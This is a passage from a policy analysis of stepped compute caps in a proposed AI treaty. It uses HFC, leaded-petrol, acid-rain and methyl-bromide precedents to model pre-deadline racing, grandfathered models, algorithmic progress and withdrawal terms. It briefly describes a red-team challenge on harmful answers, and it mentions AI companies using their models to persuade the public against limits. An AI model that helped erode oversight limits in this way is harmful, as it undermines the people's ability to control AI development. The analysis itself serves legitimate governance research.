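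The United States later adopted its own schedule in a law signed on 27 December 2020. The limits began on 1 January 2022 and step down to 15 percent of the baseline by 2036. American importers had the same reason to stockpile in 2021 as European importers had in 2014. But companies have reported to EPA under the new programme only since 2022, according to EPA's *Analysis of 2022–2025 HFC Allocation Program Data* (2026). The programme's own data therefore do not cover 2021, and the size of any American surge is unclear.

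### Credits for cutting early

A government can also encourage companies to make cuts before a limit requires them, by letting them count those cuts toward later limits. The United States did this when it took lead out of petrol. In March 1985, EPA announced that refiners would have to lower the lead in leaded petrol from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.5 in July 1985 and 0.1 in January 1986. Refiners that used less lead than the limit allowed during 1985 could keep the difference as a credit and use it until the end of 1987.

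Suppose a refinery made 100 million gallons of gasoline at the start of 1985 with 0.8 grams of lead per gallon, when the limit was 1.1. It would have earned a credit for the 30 million grams it saved. In 1986, when the limit was 0.1, it could have used this credit to make 75 million gallons with 0.5 grams each. Its total lead use would have been the same as if it had met both limits exactly, but it would have cut sooner and gained time to install new equipment. Refiners used the option heavily, building up credits in 1985 and drawing on them over the next two years.

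Kerr and Newell (2003) studied technology adoption under the wider programme by following American refineries from 1971 to 1995. They found that tighter lead limits led refineries to adopt a process that raises octane without lead, and that trading lead permits made adoption more efficient by encouraging refineries with low costs to go first. They did not measure how much earlier refiners cut lead because of the credits alone.

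Credits keep the total constant only if companies would otherwise have polluted up to the limit. A refinery that was already using 0.8 grams would earn a credit for doing nothing and could release more lead later. The people running such a scheme have to guess what each company would have done anyway, the same problem researchers have when measuring a rush.

The Acid Rain Program, which limited sulphur dioxide from American power stations, shows how plants behaved before a limit took effect, both with and without credits. Congress created it in 1990. The first phase began in 1995 and covered mainly the dirtiest coal-burning plants. The second began in 2000, tightened the limits and covered most of the others.

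Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014) tested whether the announcement raised emissions before 1995, as the theory of the green paradox predicts. They found strong evidence that coal prices fell and some sign that power stations burned more coal, but no evidence that they switched to coal with more sulphur. They conclude that the mechanism may have operated but that market conditions and other regulations kept it from producing a green paradox. Those regulations partly restrained emissions before the limit took effect, as a freeze in a compute treaty would restrain compute before its caps began.

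Between the two phases, plants emitted less than the first phase allowed instead of rushing to emit more, and they saved the unused permits for use after 2000. Saveable permits explain this better than the steps do, although comparing only the two deadlines could suggest otherwise. A plant that cut emissions early in the late 1990s could profit from it later, an option most plants lacked in the early 1990s.

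Credits would suit an aggregate quota on compute better than a per-run cap. A country with an annual quota of 10^27 FLOP that used 8×10^26 could save the rest for the following year without raising the total allowed over the two years. Under a per-run cap, a saved credit would have to permit training a model above the limit, which the cap is meant to prevent. Even with a quota, a developer could save credits for several years and spend them all on one very large run unless the treaty also limited the size of each run.

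Some governments have avoided the problem by banning the saving of allowances. Countries could not carry unused CFC allowances into a later year. According to the *Summary* (2023) by AHRI, the air-conditioning industry's trade association, American HFC allowances also last for one calendar year and companies cannot bank them. This keeps later limits firm, but a company gets nothing for cutting more than it has to.

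### Comparing the cases

The table counts notice from the most definite announcement, so developers in a similar position might have heard rumours much earlier.

| Case | Timetable | Notice | Response before the limit | Effect on total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix Islands fishing | one date, 2015 | 16 months | 130% more fishing, though El Niño may explain some or all of it | benefit delayed by up to 18 months |
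| US truck engines | one date for soot, 2007; nitrogen oxides phased in by 2010 | 6 years | about 31,000 trucks; other estimates run from none to 104,000 | similar number of trucks, more pollution from those bought early |
| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | one date, 1976 | 21 months | several large tests in the last months, perhaps already planned | unclear |
| EU refrigerants | steps from 2015 | 8 months | sales up 61% before the first limit, no similar surge before later ones | probably raised |
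| US refrigerants | steps from 2022 | 12 months | unclear | unclear |
| US leaded petrol | steps in 1985 and 1986 | 4 and 10 months | early cuts, in return for credits | roughly unchanged if credits matched real cuts |
| US acid rain | phases in 1995 and 2000 | 4 and 9 years | perhaps slightly more coal before 1995, early cuts before 2000 | no clear increase before 1995; later cuts came sooner |

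No government has tried both timetables on the same activity, so the table cannot show that either one causes less racing. The largest well-documented surge, in HFCs, came before a stepped schedule, but HFCs are easy to store and foreign factories could quickly supply more. Truck buyers had to wait for factories with limited capacity, which may be why truck production rose by only about a fifth in 2002. If Europe had banned HFCs on a single date, importers might have stockpiled even more.

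Comparisons within a single case are somewhat more informative. Europe's importers rushed to import before the first limit, when nothing restricted them, and had little room to do so afterwards. Truck buyers rushed to buy before 2007 and apparently again before 2010, because the 2007 standards did not restrict how many trucks they could buy. Whether an earlier limit already restricts what people want to do early seems to matter more than whether a limit is one of several.

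All of these numbers are hard to apply to AI because of differences in what can be stored. Developers cannot stockpile chip time the way importers stockpiled HFCs, but they can keep using a finished model. The trucks are a closer comparison because they also stay in use, although they eventually wear out.

The increases can at least give a sense of scale. If developers responded as strongly as the Phoenix Islands fishers may have, and put all the extra compute into their largest runs, those runs would be about six months ahead of the usual trend of fivefold growth a year. A response like that of Europe's HFC importers would put them three and a half months ahead, and one like the rise in truck production before October 2002 would put them less than two months ahead. AI developers may well race harder than these groups did, because none of the groups thought that being ahead on the day of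 the limit could decide which of them led the industry afterwards.

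## Why lasting models and better algorithms change the comparison

A developer who finishes a large AI model before a cap takes effect can keep running it and copy it at almost no cost, whereas importers who stock up on a refrigerant before a quota eventually use it up. Splitting a cut into steps therefore does less to reduce the rush to beat the cap than it would for a refrigerant. Training methods also improve every year, so a cap has to keep falling just to hold capability constant.

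### Gas runs out, models do not

Suppose a firm uses 100 tonnes of a refrigerant a year and stores another 100 tonnes before a quota cuts its purchases to 50 tonnes a year. It can keep using 100 tonnes a year for two years, which empties its store. If its quota then falls to 25 tonnes, it has to stock up again before that cut or use less.

A model's weights, the parameters that training produces, can be reused indefinitely. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading downloadable models take up about one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable hard drive.

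A model can still go out of date when rivals train better ones, but a cap delays this by stopping them from training anything as large.

### A bigger prize before the first limit

The earlier model of racing split the total tightening, D, into n equal prizes of D/n, one for each step. That works for phasing down a gas, but if old AI models stay legal, one very large training run before the first limit still provides an advantage when the later limits take effect.

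Let s be the share of the later prizes that the early run secures. The prize before the first limit rises from D/n to D/n + s(D − D/n), and each later prize shrinks to (1 − s)D/n, so the total is still D. The table compares the original assumption, s = 0, with s = 0.75, using the same invented values as before (D = 12, b = c = 1 and F = 2). With these values, a developer's effort equals the prize, and the developer races only for prizes above 2.

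| Number of steps | s = 0: effort before first limit | s = 0: before each later limit | s = 0.75: effort before first limit | s = 0.75: before each later limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | – | 12 | – |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 9.4 | 0 |

Three steps now reduce peak effort only from 12 to 10, whereas before they reduced it to a third. With seven steps, which previously ended the racing, the developer still makes an effort of 9.4 before the first limit. Adding more steps hardly helps, because the first prize never falls below sD, which is 9 here. In this example, steps can end the racing only if s is below one sixth.

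No one knows the true value of s, but it is higher the longer the early model stays ahead of legal models. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that diminishing returns to compute shrink the advantage of very large models over time, which would lower s.

If old AI models stay legal, the date of the first limit matters even more than it did in the original model, because a freeze on the day of the announcement removes most of the first prize.

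### If old models had to be withdrawn

A treaty could instead require developers to stop using any model above a limit on the day that limit takes effect. A developer that finished a run of Grok 4's size two months before the deadline would then have two months to earn back about $490 million. Most developers would probably stop launching such runs well before the deadline, and there would be little commercial reason to race before any step down in the limit.

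The treaty could also let developers use old models for, say, one more year after each limit. Models would then behave more like stored gas, and the assumption of equal prizes would be more accurate.

Withdrawing old models would be expensive for the customers who depend on them, and hard to verify. Training leaves many copies of a model on different chips, along with saved versions from earlier in the run. Even a developer that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival government, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Inspectors could enforce a ban on selling access to an old model, because a company could hardly serve millions of customers in secret. But the company, or its government, could keep using the model privately for research.

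Developers could also use an old model to train its replacement through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with about 3 percent of its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A developer required to withdraw a model could spend the last few weeks using it to generate training data for a model below the limit. To prevent that, the treaty would also have to restrict the use of the old model's outputs.

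### Effective compute

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less training compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a chosen starting date. If developers now need only a third of the compute they needed a year ago, the gain is 3, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to one of 3×10^26 FLOP using last year's methods.

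The best-known estimate of the yearly gain, about threefold, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It uses data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pretraining, the main stage of training.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The paper combines 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and uses the equation C = k log F + b, where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. Models in the same family share the same b, so comparing larger and smaller ones gives k, the benefit of extra compute, which averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which reduced the compute needed by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

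The weak point is k, which Ho and colleagues estimated from only twelve of Meta's Llama models. One Llama family implies a fourfold gain per year, and another implies a twentyfold gain.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly later developers match a capability that someone has already reached. For each level of capability, it tracks the smallest training run to have reached that level by each date. The median efficiency gain across levels is sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average is almost sixtyfold. The method is sensitive to unusual models, and results for individual levels range from about twofold to 30,000-fold. The author's own estimate is twentyfold a year.

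| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, overall guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, catching up | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, because some are statistical intervals and others are personal judgements. Newer work has not settled the matter, and in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Tadepalli still found estimates that differed by a factor of ten.

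If old models stay in use, developers can use them to help train smaller legal models. MIRI's measure is therefore the best guide to how soon the smaller models will match the old ones. Progress beyond the old models may well be slower.

### How fast a cap has to fall

The earlier timetable starts with a freeze at 5×10^26 FLOP and then lowers the cap in steps. The table shows how many FLOP it would take, using day-0 methods, to match the largest legal run at each point.

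| Time | Limit | 3-fold progress | 6-fold progress | 10-fold progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 5×10^26 | 5×10^26 | 5×10^26 | 5×10^26 |
| Just before month 12 | 5×10^26 | 1.5×10^27 | 3×10^27 | 5×10^27 |
| Month 12 | 10^26 | 3×10^26 | 6×10^26 | 10^27 |
| Month 18 | 2.5×10^25 | 1.3×10^26 | 3.7×10^26 | 7.9×10^26 |
| Month 24 | 10^25 | 9×10^25 | 3.6×10^26 | 10^27 |
| Month 36 | 10^25 | 2.7×10^26 | 2.2×10^27 | 10^28 |

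With threefold progress, the cut at month 12 brings new models below the old record of 5×10^26. With sixfold progress, a new model at the lower limit is still slightly better than the old record. With tenfold progress, none of the cuts brings new models below it.

Capability can also rise during the freeze. Even with threefold progress, a model trained at the end of the first year is worth three times the old record, and grandfathering lets the developer keep it. This gives developers a reason to do one more record-size run with the latest methods just before the cut. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms and data would add about 0.3 units a year on their scale if training compute stayed fixed, which is about half the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They put total progress among leading models at 0.55 units a year, so a freeze that everyone obeyed would roughly halve the pace.

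If the limit after t years is L(t) and methods improve by a factor of g each year, the largest legal run has an effective compute of L(t) × g^t. This stays constant only if L(t) = L(0)/g^t, so the cap has to fall by a factor of at least g every year to keep effective compute from growing. If methods improve threefold a year, the cap has to fall by 67 percent a year, or about 9 percent a month. The annual cut is 83 percent at sixfold progress and 90 percent at tenfold.

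The example timetable lowers the cap fiftyfold in two years, or about sevenfold a year, which is fast enough to offset algorithmic progress of threefold or sixfold a year but not tenfold. After month 24 the cap stops falling, and capability starts to rise again. A run of 10^25 FLOP matches the old record about 3.6 years after day 0 with threefold progress, and after 2.2 years with sixfold progress. A sudden cutoff at 10^25 FLOP on day 0 would lose its effect on the same dates. A one-time cutoff therefore becomes less effective every year unless governments lower it later or restrict research.

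This gives frequent small steps a purpose, whereas in the earlier arithmetic they only prolonged the period of large runs. If progress is threefold a year and governments lower the cap once a year, capability triples between cuts. To keep capability below a fixed ceiling, governments would have to set the cap so that it starts each year at a third of the ceiling. With monthly cuts, it could start each month about 9 percent below the ceiling.

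But nobody knows the right rate in advance. If governments plan for threefold algorithmic progress a year and get tenfold, after two years the largest legal models will have 11 times the effective compute governments intended. Measuring progress along the way could help. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two or three months, but their method also gave false alarms in 38 percent of cases with no acceleration.

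Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A breakthrough of that size would put a steadily falling cap about two years behind.

A falling cap eventually reaches runs too small to inspect, which MIRI's proposed research ban is meant to prevent. A cap that starts at 10^25 FLOP and falls to match algorithmic progress would reach 10^22 in a little over six years if algorithms improve threefold a year, and in three years if they improve tenfold. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes 16 H100s about a week. MIRI chose to start monitoring at that level partly so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident. Under the ban, inspectors would let monitored runs use only algorithms that existed before the agreement.

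Lowering the cap this way makes the last big run before the first limit more valuable. Under a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP, legal models would match an old model trained with 5×10^26 FLOP after about eighteen months if methods improve threefold a year, or six and a half months at MIRI's twentyfold rate. If the cap falls as fast as methods improve, legal models never match the old one, and s approaches 1 in the model of racing. A treaty that holds new models at a constant level therefore depends even more on an early first limit, or on a rule against using the old models.

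### Whether a cap would slow the algorithms

A cap would not have to fall as fast if it also slowed research on better methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested whether caps would slow this research, using 36 pretraining innovations from Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he looked up the original paper and estimated the FLOP used in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps.

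Even very strict caps would have allowed about half of the 36 innovations. This is true of a cap on total operations set at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and of a cap on hardware set at eight H100s. Nine of the innovations needed almost no FLOP, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. The experiments for the original Transformer used about 4×10^19 FLOP, or 1/250,000 of what a single run could use under a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

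Barnett's caps limited a researcher's total compute in a given period, so they were stricter than a per-run cap at the same level. A per-run cap of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would probably have affected very little of this research.

This result is uncertain. The papers often leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the innovations may have needed more compute than Barnett counted, although researchers under a cap would probably economise. He also left out post-training and the secret methods of the leading companies. The compute used for innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap near that level might then slow research.

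Some methods may pay off only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale and that most came from the switch to the Transformer. In its experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. If much of the measured progress came from training larger models, a freeze would slow further progress, and the cap could fall more slowly than the rule suggests. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, far below any proposed cap. Epoch AI also observes that models had recently improved with little growth in training compute, which it attributes mainly to better data.

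A cap could even speed up research on better algorithms, because companies barred from using their chips for large training runs could use them for experiments instead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes in its economic model that four times as much research compute doubles the pace of progress, so the effect could be considerable even with diminishing returns.

Old models might do some of this research themselves. Tadepalli estimated whether AI research done by AI could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff, and it did in 49 percent of his simulations. It happened in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. His simulations leave out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which a cap might cause, so 49 percent could be too high under a cap. But if a grandfathered model can do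 this research, a schedule based on past rates of progress probably won't be strict enough.

### Gains without a new large run

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Epoch AI lists estimates that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained the equivalent of about a tenfold increase in training compute on some science and mathematics tests. With the same gain, a grandfathered model trained with 5×10^26 FLOP would match an unimproved one trained with 5×10^27 on such tasks.

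A treaty that grandfathers old models therefore has to specify how much further training they may receive. Of the four proposals with numerical limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the draft by Scher and colleagues bans post-training above a set level. Miotti and colleagues would regulate post-training.

Training totals also miss what a model gains by computing for longer when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing rules based on training compute impose no duties on inference. These gains also make the estimates of progress harder to interpret. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The newer one performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because its answers were much longer.

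The extra cost may not deter anyone. The same post cites a study in which AI systems developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, so an attacker could afford to run a model many times longer. Harder tasks would cost more. Barnett points out that if dangerous abilities required very heavy inference, only large clusters could provide it, and inspectors would already be watching those. But a per-run cap would leave companies with more chips for inference, and they could legally use all of them to get more out of their old models. An aggregate quota on chips or total computation would limit both inference and training.

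## Whether later steps are kept, delayed or brought forward

A cap has to keep falling for years to offset better algorithms, so most of a stepped schedule is a promise about what later governments will do. Developers will decide how much to train, build and lobby long before the later steps are due, based partly on how likely they think those governments are to keep the promise.

### How expectations change behaviour

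In the earlier model of racing, with three equal steps and old models that mostly keep their advantage, the developer made an effort of 10 before the first limit. Of this, 4 came from the first step and 6 from the advantage an oversized model would keep after the two later steps. If the developer thinks each later step has a chance p of happening, its effort is 4 + 6p. This is 7 at even odds and 4 if the developer expects governments to drop both steps.

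This is a poor reason to make weak promises, because the developer hurries less only when it expects to train large models later anyway. It will also keep building, so by the time the date comes it has more chips, staff and customers to lose than when governments set the schedule. The cut would then do more damage, and governments are more tempted to postpone it. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that looked best when governments announced it no longer looks best when they have to carry it out.

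Doubt about a step also makes lobbying worthwhile. Suppose a step would cost a company $10 billion in lost business and a campaign against it costs $50 million. The campaign is worth the money if it lowers the chance of the step by more than half a percentage point. Nobody would pay for the campaign if the step were certain to happen. A schedule with several steps gives companies more chances to lobby, although less is at stake each time. A single distant deadline can also be postponed, which delays the whole cap.

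Developers may instead expect limits to come early, as the CFC ban did when governments moved it from 2000 to 1996. If a developer fears that a limit due in month 24 will come in month 12, it allows half as much time to train its largest model, so the model is smaller. But it also rushes to train sooner, and if month 12 passes without a limit, it can start training another model.

Under the Montreal Protocol, countries get six months' notice before a tighter limit takes effect. With a compute cap, even that short a notice period would leave time for one training run above the new limit unless a freeze was already in force.

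### What governments gain by going slowly

Governments would know little about the right limit at the start, and a phased schedule would give them time to learn. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a technical body would test models that developers train within the limits and use the results to help decide whether the thresholds need to change. Scher and colleagues expect that some algorithmic progress may continue despite their proposed ban on such research. They also point out that a new way of prompting could make an old model much better at some tasks without further training. A schedule with several limits would give such a body results at several levels of compute before it had to recommend a final limit.

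Governments and inspectors also get practice at working together. Inspectors carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years of the START I nuclear treaty, even though Washington and Moscow deeply distrusted each other when they agreed to them. Two governments that have watched each other obey a freeze may accept a deeper cut more readily.

But after an easy first step, the next can take a long time. According to Scher and colleagues, the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. A ban on all nuclear tests did not open for signature until 1996 and has still not entered into force.

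### Methyl bromide after its deadline

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers use to kill pests in the soil before planting. The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing and importing it by January 2005, and developing countries by 2015. US law would have ended production in 2001, but American growers won a delay and Congress moved the date to 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004).

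The treaty also allows exemptions for critical uses. According to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a use is critical if going without the gas would significantly disrupt a market and growers have no technically and economically feasible alternative. Countries send in requests, experts review them, and the parties decide how much to allow.

For 2005, countries submitted more than 140 requests totalling 18,700 tonnes, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). The parties granted 16,050 tonnes, as UN News' *Parties to UN-backed treaty further reduce use of ozone-destroying pesticide* (2005) reported. The table shows what happened afterwards.

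| Year | Exemptions (tonnes) | Share of the 2005 amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 100% |
| 2006 | about 13,400 | 84% |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 44% |
| 2010 | 3,572 | 22% |
| 2012 | 1,261 | 8% |
| 2014 | 484 | 3% |
| 2015 | 745 | 5% |
| 2020 | 83 | 0.5% |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 0.02% |

Exemptions rose in 2015, when developing countries reached their own deadline and could also apply. Over the whole period, the exemptions totalled about 61,000 tonnes, nearly four times the first year's amount. Three quarters of that total came in the first four years.

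At first the exemptions almost cancelled the final step. The United States was allowed to use 37 percent of its baseline in 2005, partly from stocks, whereas the treaty had limited developed countries to 30 percent in the two years before the ban. Delegates later saw the same problem in a proposal for developing countries to cut consumption by 95 percent in 2012, three years before their ban. According to a meeting report from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the objection was that exemptions after the ban could easily exceed the 5 percent allowed before it.

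According to Morrissey (2006), in *Methyl Bromide and Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, American agribusiness pressed for the exemptions, while environmental groups and some other countries resisted them. David Doniger of the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) argued that all American users together had used 15 percent less methyl bromide in 2003 than the supposedly critical ones claimed for 2005. The campaign group PANNA reported his figure, which needs some caution because both groups opposed the exemptions and NRDC was suing EPA over them.

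The exemptions shrank, probably because growers had to justify them again in each round while alternatives improved. The parties called them "limited, temporary derogations" in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.II/1*, and later requests were supposed to avoid any increase. By 2013 the American share had fallen to 2.2 percent of baseline, although EPA (2015) was still authorising production and imports for 2016. The last recipient was Canada, for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. Canada promised not to apply for 2026, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*.

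Some growers may have used old stocks, so smaller exemptions don't prove that growers had switched to alternatives. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel thinks that unreported stocks may still hold about 1,000 tonnes. Growers also knew early that the ban would have exemptions, because the experts began reviewing requests for them in 2003. This probably gave growers less reason to stockpile and to hurry towards alternatives, but the two effects can't be separated using the figures.

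A slow decline of this kind would do more harm under a compute cap, because models trained under the exemptions would stay in use. The technical body in MIRI's draft could also exempt runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving cars, under its oversight and subject to an American or Chinese veto. One of the methyl bromide rules would be worth copying. Countries may produce more gas for a critical use only if existing stocks can't supply it, and a treaty could similarly require a developer to show that no existing model can do the job.

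### The delay of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also applies in stages. Its bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, both on time. The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later.

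An amending law known as the Omnibus delayed the first of these dates by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by twelve months, to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late and that some countries had not yet named their enforcement authorities. It also wanted to reduce costs for businesses. These were real problems, but the Commission had known for some time that the standards were late. In July 2025, a Commission spokesman had publicly ruled out a two-year pause requested by a group of European companies.

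A company that believed the spokesman and paid to comply early did worse than one that waited, and companies may remember this when the new dates approach. The high-risk duties do not limit training, so the episode provides little evidence about racing. The delay did extend grandfathering, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change them significantly. Companies gained another year or more to release systems that qualify.

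In both cases, the people who had to comply were not ready, which gave governments a reason to relax a limit they had already enacted. The CFC schedule was brought forward, largely because the main producers had substitutes to sell. AI developers have no comparable substitute for larger training runs, so their later limits seem more likely to be delayed than brought forward, unless an accident frightens governments.

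### What governments may lose while they wait

A delayed step may also become impossible. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists fifteen developments that could stop governments from restraining AI and judges how easily each could be reversed. The table gives some of his examples.

| How hard to reverse | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5 | better algorithms; training or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model |
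| Difficult | 6 | chips spread over too many places to track; a society that depends on AI |
| Reversible | 4 | company influence; states refusing inspections |

Barnett's list reflects his judgement rather than measurements, and he works at MIRI, which favours an early halt. Still, several items on it would make a later step more likely to be delayed. As more businesses and armed forces rely on AI, a cut would harm them more. AI companies will have more money for lobbying and could use their own models to persuade the public. Governments that see a ban coming might also secretly stockpile chips so they could continue AI work after it starts. A long schedule would give states more time for this kind of anticipatory racing.

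Barnett is mainly warning governments that do nothing, so his argument is a stronger objection to a late first step than to steps in general. An immediate freeze with a register of chips would prevent larger training runs and make it harder for hardware to disappear. But algorithms would still improve, and a model trained legally under the freeze could turn out to be dangerous.

Governments could adopt some of his recommendations before any cap exists. They could require new chips to report their location, keep chip manufacturing in a few countries, and steer small buyers towards renting computing power in large data centres. These measures would make a later cap easier to enforce and therefore more believable.

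### Who can change the limits and how countries leave

MIRI's draft gives most of the power over its limits to the United States and China, the first two members of an executive council. A technical body can propose new FLOP thresholds, but either country can veto them. If waiting would pose a security risk, the body's director-general can change a threshold at once. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

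An emergency cut of this kind gives developers no time to race before it takes effect. But if either government refuses to extend it, the old limit returns a month later. Either government can also veto an increase in the limits. The whole council must also agree to any formal amendment to the treaty.

The council would hold a conference for all members after three years and then every three years. Scher and colleagues accept that this may be too slow. If their research ban failed and methods improved threefold a year, the same limit would allow 27 times as much effective compute by the next conference. The technical body could respond sooner, but only if both governments agreed.

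A country could leave with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Other countries could still act against it, by force if necessary, if it then tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that such terms are hard to enforce, since North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty despite sanctions. They suggest stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

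Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends requiring only four months' notice to withdraw, so that members do not fall behind if a country outside the treaty buys enough chips to match the leading members. They would need to be free to respond before that country's data centre was ready, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Scher and colleagues want a long notice period so that others can secure the departing country's chips. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause altogether.

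MIRI's draft has no end date, while Finke's proposal would end the first phase of its agreement after five years. During that phase, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

An end date gives developers a reason to prepare for a burst of training. A large data centre takes about two years to build, so a company could start one in year three and have it ready when the limit expired. Finke recognises this problem and adds that the expiry date would be an obvious time for lobbying. Governments also tend to leave such decisions late. In 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START, a later nuclear treaty, days before it was due to expire.

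### Dates, evidence or votes

A treaty can lower its limit automatically on fixed dates, when evidence shows the need, or only after a new vote. These methods differ mainly in what happens if governments fail to agree.

| What brings the next step | If governments do nothing | Effect on racing | How the step can slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | the limit falls | strong reason to race before the first limit | governments change the date, or a country leaves |
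| Evidence | the limit stays until someone accepts the evidence | developers race without knowing the date | developers hide results, or experts disagree |
| A fresh vote | the limit stays | weak at first, stronger as a vote approaches | one country's veto may be enough |

Suppose two governments must agree on any decision, and each has an 80 percent chance of favouring the next cut, independently of the other. If the cut needs a vote, both have to favour it, which happens 64 percent of the time. If the cut is automatic and only a joint decision can cancel it, it goes ahead 96 percent of the time. The chance that two cuts both happen is 41 percent with votes and 92 percent with automatic dates.

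The gap would be smaller in practice, because the same events would often push both governments in the same direction. A government that opposed an automatic cut might also cheat or withdraw. The EU's dates were automatic too, but legislators changed them, so how firm a fixed date is depends on the rules for amending it.

When the later steps are more credible, developers also race harder before the first limit. In the model at the start of this section, the developer's effort would be 7.8 if the later cuts needed votes and 9.8 if they were automatic. An immediate freeze would prevent most of that extra racing.

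Later steps could depend on evidence instead of dates or votes, but they might come too late if the treaty required proof of danger first. Barnett argues that nobody can reliably recognise a point of no return before passing it. Developers would also control much of the evidence. OpenAI set a condition of this kind for the pause it announced in September 2026, and the company itself would decide when its safeguards were good enough.

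The Commission first proposed something similar for the high-risk rules. These would have applied some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the two dates that became law. A compute treaty could likewise set a fixed deadline for a limit to take effect and let evidence bring it forward but not delay it. Developers would then race a little sooner in case the limit came early, so this too would work best under a freeze.

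Evidence is safer as a condition for relaxing a limit, because the limit stays in place while experts disagree, but it can still mislead. Finke warns that companies would work to meet any condition, whatever its purpose, and that someone who wanted the limits to stay could deliberately cause incidents. In one test Finke describes, people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers, and none found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days.

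## How much safety each design gives up

Racing before a deadline matters only if it makes a catastrophe more likely, and how much more likely depends on whether the danger is a state hazard or a step hazard. State hazard builds up for as long as a model of a given capability exists. Step hazard comes with each advance to a stronger model, however long the advance takes. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

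### Racing as a change in risk

Suppose a company runs a model with a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each month, and training its successor carries a one-off risk of 4 percent. If the company trains the successor after 5 months, the total risk is about 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 percent. If it waits 20 months, the total is 2 + 4 = 6 percent, because waiting has only added time with the old model. But if researchers use the wait to halve the risk of training the successor, the total falls to 2 + 2 = 4 percent.

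Suppose a cap stops the company from training the successor at all. The old model alone then carries a risk of about 2.4 percent over two years. If the company instead rushes out the successor just before the cap, and the new model carries a risk of 0.2 percent a month, the two-year risk is almost 9 percent. Most caps would let the company keep the new model, so the gap would keep growing.

### Gan's model

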